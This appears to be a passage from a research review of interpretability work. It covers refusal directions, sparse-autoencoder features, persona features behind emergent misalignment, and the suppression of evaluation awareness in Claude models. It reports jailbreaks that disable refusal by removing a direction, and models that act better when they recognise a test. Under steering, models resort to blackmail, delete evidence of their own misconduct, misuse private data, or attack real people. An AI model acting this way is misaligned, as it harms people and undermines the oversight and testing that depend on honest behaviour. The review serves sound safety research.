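The model refused almost all the harmful prompts in every row, so these results could show little difference between the directions. The directions were less interchangeable at lower strengths. In Llama, steering along the direction for inappropriate topics or the one for incomplete requests made the model refuse 30% of the harmless prompts, but the first direction made it refuse 60% of the harmful prompts and the second only 46%. Joad and colleagues' description of the trade-offs as nearly identical therefore fits strong steering better than mild steering.

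The directions also changed how the model refused. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model replied that it didn't understand the question when steered along the direction for incomplete requests, that it had no body when steered along the direction for unsupported requests, and that stealing was wrong when steered along a safety direction. The contrast was clearest in Gemma, where steering along the direction for unsupported requests made the model cite its limits in every refusal. In Llama, the most common type of refusal along that direction accounted for only 40% of responses.

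Removal experiments showed that one direction does not contain the whole mechanism. When Joad and colleagues removed a direction computed from safety prompts, Gemma stopped making most of its safety refusals but still refused 34% of the incomplete requests it had refused before, and 45% of the requests in each of the other three non-safety sets. The result depended heavily on which prompts they used to compute the direction. In a separate test on Gemma with a mixed set of requests, removing any one of the eleven directions left at least 85% of refusals in place. Adding any of the eleven can therefore cause refusal, even though most refusals don't depend on that direction.

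To find what the directions share, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of learned features. At each of three layers, they listed the 1,000 features, out of 16,384, that fired most selectively on each kind of refused prompt. Any two lists from the same layer shared between 731 and 977 features, while two random lists of that length would share about 61. This suggests a common core, with smaller groups of features specific to certain subjects or styles of refusal. Some overlap was likely anyway, because ten of the eleven lists used the same pool of harmless prompts for comparison.

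Steering along the average of just ten top features also raised refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. Randomly chosen features had much weaker and less consistent effects. The meaning of the shared features is less certain. GPT-4 labelled one of them "Malware and doxxing requests" based on crime prompts and "Translate/Transcribe Attached Media" based on unsupported requests.

### Adjusting refusal and protecting it

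A developer who wants a chat model to refuse somewhat more often can steer along one direction, choose a strength and measure the results. It doesn't matter much for this purpose that other directions exist, but the choice of direction does affect how often the model refuses needlessly. Wollschläger and colleagues found that, at any given rate of needless refusal, steering along their optimised directions made models refuse more harmful requests than steering along the difference of means.

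The hypothesis has also improved training against jailbreaks. Yu and colleagues trained three models to refuse harmful requests without the refusal direction, which forced them to rely on other signs of harm. The models became much more resistant to jailbreaks, with less compute than earlier forms of adversarial training required. This could not have worked if the original direction were the only possible basis for refusal. A more detailed hypothesis did not always help. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), which tested a related method on Llama-3-8B, reports that one fixed direction balanced robustness and general ability better than a separate direction for each layer or directions recomputed during training.

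Training a model with one direction removed does not establish what happens when a jailbreak suppresses others. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) found that losing a single direction was enough to disable refusal in the four models they examined. The other directions could trigger refusal when researchers added them, but they did not take over when the main one failed, so the existence of cones does not mean that refusal has backups.

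Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traces this fragility partly to repetitive training data. In a 1-billion-parameter model, the narrow structure of refusal was associated with training examples that all began in much the same way. Training on more varied openings spread refusal over more dimensions and made it harder to remove.

Coalson and Hong train models to have the missing backups. In each round of training, they find a direction that the model currently relies on to refuse, block it along with those from earlier rounds, and train the model to refuse harmful requests without them. On harmless requests, they block nothing and train the model to stay close to its original answers. Across five models and six kinds of jailbreak, the average success rate of attacks fell to 1.6%, the lowest of the methods compared. The models still answered 88.5% of harmless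 prompts on average. One baseline defence cut the average success rate against Llama-2-7B from 14.2% to 2.2%, but it also cut the share of prompts the model answered in a test of needless refusal from 72% to 30%.

These results apply only to the six jailbreaks and the directions that the training found. Refusal may have other weak points, since Wollschläger and colleagues say they can't rule out undiscovered regions that also control it. Hardening one direction, or several, therefore doesn't prove that the whole refusal mechanism is secure.

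## Superposition and sparse autoencoders: interventions built on a disputed theory

Joad and colleagues used the learned features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find what different kinds of refusal have in common. Researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons seemed too muddled to interpret. The usual explanation is superposition, the theory that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by packing unrelated concepts into the same neurons. If this theory is right, changing one neuron disturbs several concepts, so engineers should intervene on learned features instead. Many researchers have done this successfully, but in 2026 several teams argued that neurons are much easier to interpret than the theory implies.

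### Three concepts in two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose values can be positive or negative, and has to represent three concepts: boats, anger and French text. It can give each concept its own direction, with the three spaced evenly around a circle:

*boats = (1, 0), anger = (−0.5, 0.87), French = (−0.5, −0.87)*

Later layers measure a concept by taking the activation's dot product with the concept's direction and setting negative results to 0. A calm English text about boats gives the activation (1, 0). Its dot product is 1 with the boat direction and −0.5 with both the anger and French directions, so later layers detect only boats. They detect anger or French equally well when either appears alone.

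Problems arise when concepts occur together. An angry text about boats gives the activation (0.5, 0.87), and both concepts score 0.5 instead of 1. An angry French text about boats gives (0, 0), the same activation as a text with none of the three concepts. Packing concepts this way is therefore worthwhile only if they rarely occur together.

A researcher who examined these neurons one at a time would find them confusing, because the first neuron's value changes for all three concepts, and the second rises for anger and falls for French. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains the idea with five concepts in two neurons. Real layers have thousands of neurons, which leaves room for far more directions that barely overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, 2022) used small networks in which researchers could follow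 the whole process.

Polysemantic neurons don't prove that a network uses superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways they can arise. In the simplest, two neurons represent only two concepts, along the diagonal directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both concepts, even though there are as many neurons as concepts and the concepts don't interfere with each other.

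### How an SAE separates concepts

An SAE tries to recover the original concepts from the mixture. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) gives the standard form, which has two steps:

*f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)*

*ĥ = W₂f + b₂*

Here *h* is the activation and *f* is a much longer list of numbers, one for each feature. The second step multiplies each feature's value by that feature's direction and adds up the results to get *ĥ*, a reconstruction of *h*. The *W*s and *b*s are learned weights. In the original design, training minimises

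*loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)*

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises active features, so the SAE learns to describe each activation with only a few of them. λ sets the balance between the two terms. The directions have a fixed length, since otherwise the SAE could shrink the penalty by making the feature values smaller and the directions longer. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the largest few feature values.

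In the boat example, the activation (0.5, 0.87) is the sum of the boat and anger directions. But the three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount *t* to all three features doesn't change the reconstruction. The values are then 1 + *t*, 1 + *t* and *t*, and their sum is 2 + 3*t*. No feature can be negative, so the penalty is smallest when *t* = 0, which is the right answer.

The same penalty can lead to a wrong answer. Suppose boats and anger always occur together in the SAE's training text. The activation (0.5, 0.87) has a length of 1, so a single feature pointing that way can reconstruct it with a value of 1. The penalty is then half what it would be with two features. The SAE will therefore learn one "angry boats" feature, even if the network later uses the two concepts separately. A low loss means that an SAE reconstructs the activations accurately with a small penalty, but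 its features may still not be the units the network computes with.

### From neurons to features

The theory led researchers to intervene on features instead of individual neurons. They look for a feature whose description matches the concept they want and add a multiple of its direction to the activation. This is ordinary steering, except that the direction comes from a dictionary the SAE learned without labels, so researchers don't have to write contrasting sets of prompts for each new concept.

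*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) showed that the method works on Anthropic's production model Claude 3 Sonnet. For 24 hours, the company let the public talk to a version with a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature turned up. Lee (2024) reports in *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts* that the model worked the bridge into every answer. The dictionary also contained features associated with deception, racism and the creation of bioweapons, which suggested that the method could be useful for safety. Anthropic later steered 29 features related to social bias and political ideology, and the model's accuracy on a broad test of knowledge hardly changed with steering factors between −5 and 5.

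Vision models also offered some support for the theory. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used SAEs to find curve detectors that researchers had missed when they looked at single neurons.

Steering too strongly with SAE features degrades the text, as it does with other kinds of direction. *From Black Box to Controller* (2026) used SAE features to steer models towards positive sentiment and measured fluency by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less natural. Without steering, half of the continuations of neutral prompts were positive.

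| Steering strength | Positive continuations of neutral prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72.1% | 27.3 |
| 0.6 | 98.0% | 33.8 |
| 1.5 | 98.9% | 85.8 |
| 2.1 | 99.2% | 125.8 |

A strength of 0.6 gives nearly all of the benefit. Increasing it further almost quadruples perplexity for a gain of about one percentage point. A fair comparison between SAE features and another method therefore has to hold fluency constant, because otherwise one method can score higher just by being applied at greater strength.

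### Persona features behind emergent misalignment

The best-known use of SAE features in safety research concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, may start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2026) reports a 2025 OpenAI study that found the same effect after training on bad health or legal advice, in reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, and in models that had never had safety training.

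The team hypothesized that a model learns to represent many kinds of character from the text it first trains on, and that fine-tuning on bad examples strengthens the representation of an unpleasant character, which affects the model's answers on every subject. Some reasoning models wrote about taking on a "bad boy persona". If the hypothesis is true, the model should have features for such characters, and weakening them should restore good behaviour.

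The search compared each model before and after the harmful fine-tuning. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe it as a two-step procedure:

1. Run both versions of the model on the same prompts, convert the activations to SAE features, and shortlist the features whose activation changed most.
2. Steer the model with each shortlisted feature, sample many answers, and measure how often they are misaligned.

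The researchers then interpreted the features that had an effect by reading the texts that activate them most. According to OpenAI, one feature in GPT-4o responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the team called it the "toxic persona" feature. Steering the original model towards it produced misaligned answers, and steering a misaligned model away from it reduced them. The feature was active in every misaligned model the team examined, and its activity could predict whether a model would turn out misaligned.

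A follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, looked at features that had weakened. Many of them concerned explanations and advice, which is consistent with models losing a helpful character as well as gaining a toxic one. Steering misaligned models towards the feature that had weakened most brought their misalignment score below 1%, the largest improvement from any single feature.

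The second step is a partial test of whether the hypothesis added anything, because the team tested many features in the same way and most mattered less than the one it selected. However, the features were not a random sample, and the team made its selection after seeing the results. A model can also be repaired more simply, without any theory. Wang et al. found that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored alignment. For a model misaligned by insecure code, OpenAI reports that 120 examples of secure code were enough to bring the score to 0%. The feature's main advantage is as a warning sign, since a developer can check its activity without knowing which question would provoke a bad answer.

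If steering a neuron or feature changes a model's character, that alone is weak evidence that it normally controls the character. The *Neuron Persona Library* pushed each of the 442,368 MLP neurons in Qwen3-8B up and down, one at a time, and asked the model "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies (3.9%), the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Thousands of neurons can evidently change the model's stated identity if pushed hard enough, but it is unlikely that all of them normally control it. The toxic persona feature has better support because it was also active in misaligned models without steering.

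### Evidence that features are not the network's own units

OpenAI's intervention needed only a direction that affects misalignment. Superposition theory suggests the stronger claim that SAE features are the units the network uses. Several findings count against this claim.

If an SAE discovers the network's units, SAEs of different sizes should mostly find the same ones. Yet when researchers compared SAEs trained on the same activations, about a third of the features in a larger one were missing from a smaller one. Some of the missing features may be rare concepts that the smaller SAE had no room for. But larger SAEs also split features that smaller ones keep whole, so the apparent number of concepts depends partly on the SAE size the researcher picked.

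Splitting also affects steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that splitting can scatter the signal for one concept over several similar features. The usual selection method ranks features by a statistic and keeps the top few, so it may leave out useful ones. Adding similar features back, weighted by similarity, made steering more effective without harming text quality.

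A second problem is that the most common measures of SAE quality barely distinguished SAEs trained on transformers with random weights from those trained on trained models in a control experiment. One possible reason is that text already consists of many sparse elements, and a random network largely preserves this structure. Some features in trained models clearly reflect learned computation, but researchers can't use these measures to tell which ones, or how many. Similarly, in Makelov and colleagues' control, a search still found a working direction after they had replaced a layer's weights with random numbers.

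Some concepts also don't fit the idea that each concept has a single direction. *The world inside neural networks*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reviews evidence that models arrange days of the week and months of the year in loops, and historical years along a smooth curve. An SAE can approximate a loop with several features that each cover a short stretch, but moving an activation far enough along any one of them takes it off the loop, which could produce the unnatural activations that Grant and colleagues warn about.

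AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues released in 2025, was the most direct challenge to SAE steering. A language model grades each steered answer on whether it contains the intended concept, follows the user's instruction and reads fluently. An answer that fails completely on any one criterion scores zero overall, so repeating the concept endlessly doesn't earn a high score. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. SAE features did worse than simple baselines such as the difference of means, even though the concepts came from descriptions of SAE features. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also gave SAEs a lower priority that year.

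AxBench shows that SAE features, as people usually choose them, steer models poorly. It does not show whether the features' directions are bad or researchers are picking the wrong features.

### Choosing features by what they affect

Researchers usually describe a feature by the texts that activate it, but the result of an intervention depends on what the feature does to the rest of the network. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives an example in which a model is asked for the colour of grass. Two features active on the prompt both seem to represent "green". They respond to similar texts and directly promote similar words, but suppressing one changes the answer from green to red, while suppressing the other has no effect.

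The two features have different effects because of what they connect to. The effective one feeds into features for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". The other feeds into features for hex codes, the six-character codes that represent colours in software. This suggests that it should matter for questions about hex codes. When the team asked for the hex value of green, suppressing this feature changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

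They then tested whether such connections help in general. They collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, in each of which only one feature had a steering effect on a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group from most to least likely to be the effective one. The score is

*normalised rank = (rank of the effective feature − 1) / (number of features − 1)*

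so 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5 on average.

| What Opus learned about each feature | Normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and the features it connects to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Opus did little better than guessing when given only activating texts, which are what people most commonly use to label features. Connections helped more than promoted words, but the best score was still far from perfect, and ten groups are a small sample. Anthropic asks readers to treat the results like preliminary findings from a lab meeting.

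The distinction matters in safety work because auditors often have a long list of features with alarming labels. In another of Anthropic's examples, several features appeared to represent desperation, but only one had connections suggesting that it was involved in acting on desperation rather than discussing it. Steering towards that feature made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail in a fictional scenario where it normally refuses, while steering towards the others had no effect.

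AxBench's result may therefore partly reflect poor choices of features from the dictionary. If so, SAEs may be more useful for steering than the result suggests. But that wouldn't show that their features are the network's units, because a better selection rule could improve steering with any large collection of directions, including those of individual neurons.

### Circuits made of neurons

Two of AxBench's creators later questioned why researchers had abandoned neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares neurons with SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B on a simple test of subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". The test has four versions, some of which put other nouns between the subject and the verb.

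For each version, they estimated how much every unit contributed to choosing the right verb on 300 pairs of sentences and built circuits from the units with the highest scores. They then tested each circuit on 40 new pairs for faithfulness, the usual test, and for completeness, which requires the preference for the right verb to disappear when the circuit is removed. About 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect result on both tests, so the neuron circuits were about as small as those built from SAE features.

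Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs for two reasons that have little to do with superposition. The first was that they used the MLP's compressed output as the neuron baseline, although each number in that output mixes contributions from all of the neurons. When Arora and colleagues instead used the neuron values from before compression, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. Because the nonlinear function acts on each of these values separately, the network's computation is more likely to align with them than with the entries of the compressed output.

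The second was the method of estimating each unit's contribution. The standard method averages the effect of many small changes and is noisy in deep networks. RelP, a newer method, replaces the nonlinear steps with linear approximations that fit the particular input, and it closed the remaining gap.

Neurons are also more accurate because they are part of the model, so using them introduces no reconstruction error. An SAE's reconstruction is never exact, so circuits built from its features must either include an error term that nobody can interpret or leave out some of what the model computes.

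Arora and colleagues also used neurons for steering. They gave Llama questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Of the 257 high-scoring neurons they traced for this question, they picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". These matched the groups that Anthropic had found in a different model using learned features. Changing the strength of five of the six groups altered the model's top answer as expected from the group's label. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model output the capitals of other states.

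The researchers chose the neurons by hand and set the strength separately for each group, which gave the hypothesis more chances to succeed. Their test of one neuron across 50 such questions is more convincing. They could make the model answer with the state instead of the capital in most cases by changing that neuron's strength. A comparison with equally strong changes to other neurons would show how unusual this neuron's effect is.

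### "Already clean"

The dispute became public on October 15, 2026, when Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that the field misread its best evidence for superposition, some of which he had helped produce. The most famous example is a neuron in InceptionV1, a 2014 image model, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks the two share a V-shaped outline. The neuron also responds to foxes' faces and the corners of pool tables, and round shapes suppress it.

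He calls this pattern recursive generalization. A neuron starts with one function and develops related ones from it during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think its functions were an arbitrary mixture.

If superposition is correct, a smaller network should pack more unrelated concepts into each neuron, whereas on Cammarata's account its neurons should become less specific. He trained improved versions of InceptionV1 over a 300-fold range of sizes and reports the second pattern, with one neuron for all cars in a small network and many neurons for particular kinds of car in a large one. He attributes the original model's incomprehensible final layer to flaws in its architecture. After making ordinary improvements to the design,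 while keeping the size and training data the same, he found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

For language models, his evidence is an audit of Qwen3-32B that he describes as preliminary. It treats each neuron's positive and negative values as separate units, called poles. Roughly 90% of the poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. He warns that these figures depend on how far one looks into a neuron's weaker responses and on what counts as one job.

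Critics focused on that last point. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture". He thought the essay defined a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes another worry, that explaining some of what a neuron does will not guarantee a complete picture. A neuron with a harmless label could still contribute to something dangerous in combination with others.

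The essay also contrasts its 90% with a 2023 project in which Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of neurons. Zvi Mowshowitz, who surveyed the reactions, objects that the comparison isn't like for like, because the 2023 figure came from GPT-2 XL, an older model. When Cammarata re-examined that model with modern tools, he judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. Most of the rise therefore seems to come from better tools or looser standards, and the rest from better models.

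On October 30, Cammarata revised the passage about the cat and car neuron. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the passage now explains that the neuron does detect cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. Cammarata thus conceded a point about labels, but not about the theory. A single phrase that covers all the examples doesn't establish whether "cats and cars" or "V shapes" is the better description, because that depends on what later layers do with the neuron's value.

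*NeuronScope* (2026) breaks down a neuron's responses into separate conditions and groups them by similarity. With one version of the method, neurons in an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B averaged about five groups each. Such totals depend heavily on the counting rules, so a researcher who looks for one theme and a program that looks for distinct clusters can reach very different totals for similar neurons.

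### Testing the neurons

Two sets of experiments in November 2026 relied less on such judgements. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the technical companion to Cammarata's essay and uses a newer Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Neurons seem to respond to unrelated inputs mostly when their activations are weak, so this suggests that much of the apparent mixing has little effect on the model's performance.

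Tigges and colleagues also asked AI agents to write a short description of each neuron and tested what the descriptions could predict. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text seldom has anything to do with the neuron's subject. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and replaced its values with ones simulated from the description, which undid 73% of the repairable damage. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

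Shone and Dunlap, whose analysis of neurons exposed the knowledge hidden in unlearned models, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to both a question about password-cracking software and one about the Gospels. It looks polysemantic judging by its inputs, but in both cases it promotes the word "John", which is part of the name of the password cracker John the Ripper and the name of the fourth Gospel's author. In their sample, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or less.

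Shone and Dunlap then used neurons to steer models and to detect harmful text. Each MLP neuron writes to the residual stream along a fixed vector, which can serve as a steering direction without further training. They chose neurons based on what activates each one and what it contributes to the output, and found that these neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

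The most important comparison for choosing an intervention is between the vectors already inside a model and learned ones. If both steer the model equally well, the theory that neurons are too tangled to use has led researchers to do a good deal of unnecessary training. Such a result wouldn't show that every neuron is a good target, because the comparison used carefully selected neurons.

### What would survive if the theory were wrong

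The steering results would stand even if superposition turned out to be largely false. Turning up the Golden Gate Bridge feature made Claude talk about the bridge, whatever the network's true units are. If neurons have clear meanings, a useful SAE feature may be a blend of related neurons, and steering along it would have much the same effect as turning them all up. Researchers would then have used a wrong theory to find a direction that works for steering, as they did with the wrong account of colours in Othello-GPT.

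Conclusions drawn from a feature's absence are less reliable. An auditor who finds no active deception feature can safely conclude that a model is being honest only if the dictionary contains every unit involved in deception. The differences between large and small SAEs are a reason to doubt that it does. Nanda's worry about incomplete explanations also applies to a list of neurons.

Superposition could be common in the residual stream, where many SAEs are applied, even if each MLP neuron had exactly one meaning. Qwen3-8B has 442,368 MLP neurons, and each adds its own vector to a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. That is 108 vectors per dimension, so they can't all be at right angles to each other. The evidence from 2026 weakens the case for superposition in MLP neurons much more than the case for superposition in the residual stream, and researchers have not settled either question.

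Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of fine-tuned models, including some with emergent misalignment, with those of the original models, and used the differences to look for the neurons behind the trained behaviour. OpenAI's search for persona features began with the same kind of comparison, but used SAE features instead of neurons. It may have succeeded more because it compared the two models than because of the theory that made SAEs seem necessary.

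## Suppressing evaluation awareness: acting on a direction whose meaning is uncertain

In 2025 Anthropic also compared two versions of a model to find out why Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved so well in safety tests. The comparison found SAE features that seemed to be involved in recognising a test. When researchers suppressed these features, the model behaved worse in some tests. The implications for its behaviour in ordinary use depend on what the features represent.

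### When a model recognises a test

Developers look for dangerous behaviour by placing a model in invented situations, such as one where blackmail would save it from replacement. Evaluation awareness is the ability to recognise such situations as tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use, which makes good results hard to interpret.

Evaluation awareness is verbalized if the model mentions it in its answer or written reasoning, and unverbalized if only the activations show it. It does no harm if the model behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being evaluated. cheema (2026) calls this property evaluation invariance in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

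Dataconomy's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 flags its own AI safety tests* (2025) reports that Apollo Research, an outside tester, could not rule out that evaluation awareness explained part of Claude Sonnet 4.5's low deception rates. Anthropic withheld the full results of one group of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often recognised them, according to its system card (the safety report published with a model), as quoted by Willison. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months.

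### The Sonnet 4.5 experiment

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes the procedure:

1. Researchers trained an SAE on the model's middle layer. They looked for features that had become more active on misalignment tests between an early stage of post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, and the finished model. They chose four, with the labels "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "Rationalism and AI safety".
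2. They added six more features, including "living in a simulation or dream", and four directions computed from contrasting prompts. One pair of prompts was "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".
3. They steered the model away from one of these 14 directions at a time, at every token, and excluded garbled answers.
4. They counted how often the model mentioned a test and how often it took a misaligned action.

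The main test used 100 honeypots, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, the model could delete evidence of its own misconduct while the company's logging was off.

| Test | Mentioned a test, no steering | Misaligned actions, no steering | Misaligned actions, one direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction |
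| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention testing less often in the honeypots. Suppressing ten random SAE features as a control reduced these mentions by less and led to no misaligned actions. Without steering, the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage scenarios.

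The random features are a better control for the ten chosen features than for the four directions from contrasting prompts. They had the same length as the ten features, so they pushed the model equally hard. The four directions kept their original lengths, which varied and which the random features did not match. One of these four, computed from prompts about testing and ordinary conversation, produced the card's example of a model deleting the incriminating files.

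Anthropic also ran 50 longer scenarios in which another AI model played the auditor. Suppressing "fake or suspicious content" or the fictional-versus-real direction increased several kinds of bad behaviour, and the strongest effects were well outside the range seen with random features. In one scenario the model trained a content filter on private user data while acknowledging that this broke the rules.

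Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on evaluation awareness. It also saw evidence of real improvement, because the model behaved no worse than its predecessors even under the most effective suppression of that awareness.

### Repeating the experiment on later models

For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, Anthropic stopped training on scenarios that resembled its honeypots and repeated the experiment with somewhat different directions and tests. Suppression modestly increased misaligned behaviour in the audits, but random features had similar, weaker effects. On tests of deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), random features sometimes changed the scores as much as the chosen directions, and some chosen directions made the model behave better.

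Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview used three directions computed from prompts about recognising a test, being monitored, and acting differently when unobserved. Its control directions were computed from pairs of neutral sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. These are better controls than a random feature because they are computed in the same way but without the concept. Suppressing the three directions moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly by making the model more willing to help people misuse it. Effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. The neutral directions had less effect.

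### What else the directions could represent

The hypothesis is that a direction represents the model's belief that it is being tested, and that this belief is one reason the model behaves well. If both parts are true, suppressing the direction should make the model behave as it would if it believed the situation was real. Several other interpretations of the direction also predict that suppressing it will increase misbehaviour.

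One possibility is that the directions represent artificiality. Safety tests are usually artificial, so a feature for invented text would be active in most of them. The labels support this reading. The direction labelled "Fake or suspicious content" responds to false statements and made-up terms, and only two of the 14 directions came from prompts about testing an AI. To separate artificiality from testing, researchers could compare a user's short story, which is artificial but not a test, with a realistic task that the user openly calls a test. The Sonnet 4.5 experiments did not include this comparison. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) grades written reasoning under rules that don't count a prompt as recognised test material merely because it seems artificial. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) found that probes for test awareness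 in Llama-3.1-8B's activations may be responding to the layout of benchmark questions.

The difference matters because a model that believes a situation is artificial may behave worse. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. Suppressing a direction for artificiality might have made this model safer, whereas similar suppression made Sonnet 4.5 less safe in honeypots.

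The directions might also represent suspicion of other people's motives. A less suspicious model would be easier to talk into harmful tasks, which is roughly what happened. Sonnet 4.5's extra misbehaviour in audits was going along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios rather than pursuing its own goals, and Mythos Preview mainly became more helpful to people with bad intentions. Training may have linked suspicion of people's motives to suspicion of being tested. Anthropic suspects that teaching Opus 4.5 to think about why a user is asking also taught it to consider testing as a possible reason. Researchers could check this by suppressing the directions while the model handles an ordinary fraud attempt with no sign of a test. If the model became easier to fool, the directions would represent more than test awareness. The published experiments on Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview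 all used tests, so they can't show whether the directions also represent suspicion of people's motives.

Anthropic raises the possibility that the directions mix test awareness with general caution or ethics. It considers this unlikely for Sonnet 4.5 because the contrasting prompts didn't mention good or bad behaviour. This argument is weaker for Mythos Preview, since one of its three directions came from prompts about agents that behave differently when unobserved. If the directions captured general caution, suppressing them should also affect behaviour in every test. But suppression had no effect on Sonnet 4.5 in the financial crimes scenarios, where the model seldom mentioned a test even without suppression. This favours test awareness, although the sabotage scenarios fit less well because suppression changed little there even though the model always recognised them as tests.

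Research on open models shows how hard it is to separate awareness from caution. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a Llama Nemotron model with 49 billion parameters, steering to suppress awareness barely changed the self-preservation score, while steering to strengthen it lowered the score from 56.7% to 39.9%. Phrases that indicate awareness appeared in only 0.8% of answers before steering, so there may have been little to suppress. Strengthening the direction raised that figure to just 5.2%, a much smaller change than the drop in the self-preservation score. The rest of the drop could be due to unspoken awareness or to greater caution. In GPT-OSS-20b, *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that features related to sycophancy raised evaluation awareness about as much as features related to scheming.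 A change in how often a model mentions tests therefore doesn't identify what a direction represents.

Steering may damage the model by pushing its activations outside their normal range. Steering along random directions tests for this, and damage explains little of the effect in Sonnet 4.5's honeypots but probably some of it in Opus 4.5. Anthropic notes that Sonnet 4.5 deleted the files without the reasoning that usually accompanies such actions, which could mean that steering had impaired its thinking. But suppression did not significantly change Opus 4.5's performance on practical biology questions, so it can't have damaged every ability.

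Finally, a direction might control only whether the model mentions the test. The model could then still recognise tests and act accordingly after it stopped mentioning them. Alternatively, mentioning a test might itself prompt the model to behave well. Anthropic looked for an effect of unspoken awareness in 1,000 unsteered answers from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5. Among the answers that did not mention a test, the four original features predicted misalignment slightly better than chance. This suggests that the features play some part in unsteered behaviour, but they explain very little of it.

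### Directions that depend on the prompt

Researchers who compute a direction from contrasting prompts must also choose the prompts' wording. To test how much the wording matters, Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six framings that present a task as a test and six that present it as ordinary use, then combined them into 36 pairs around identical tasks. Across ten open models, directions computed from the same pair of framings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs averaged 0.37.

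Suppose the direction that represents "this is a test" has a cosine similarity of 0.37 with the one a researcher suppresses. A push of length 1 along the researcher's direction then moves the activation 0.37 along the right direction and 0.93 (the square root of 1 − 0.37²) at right angles to it, so most of the push changes something else.

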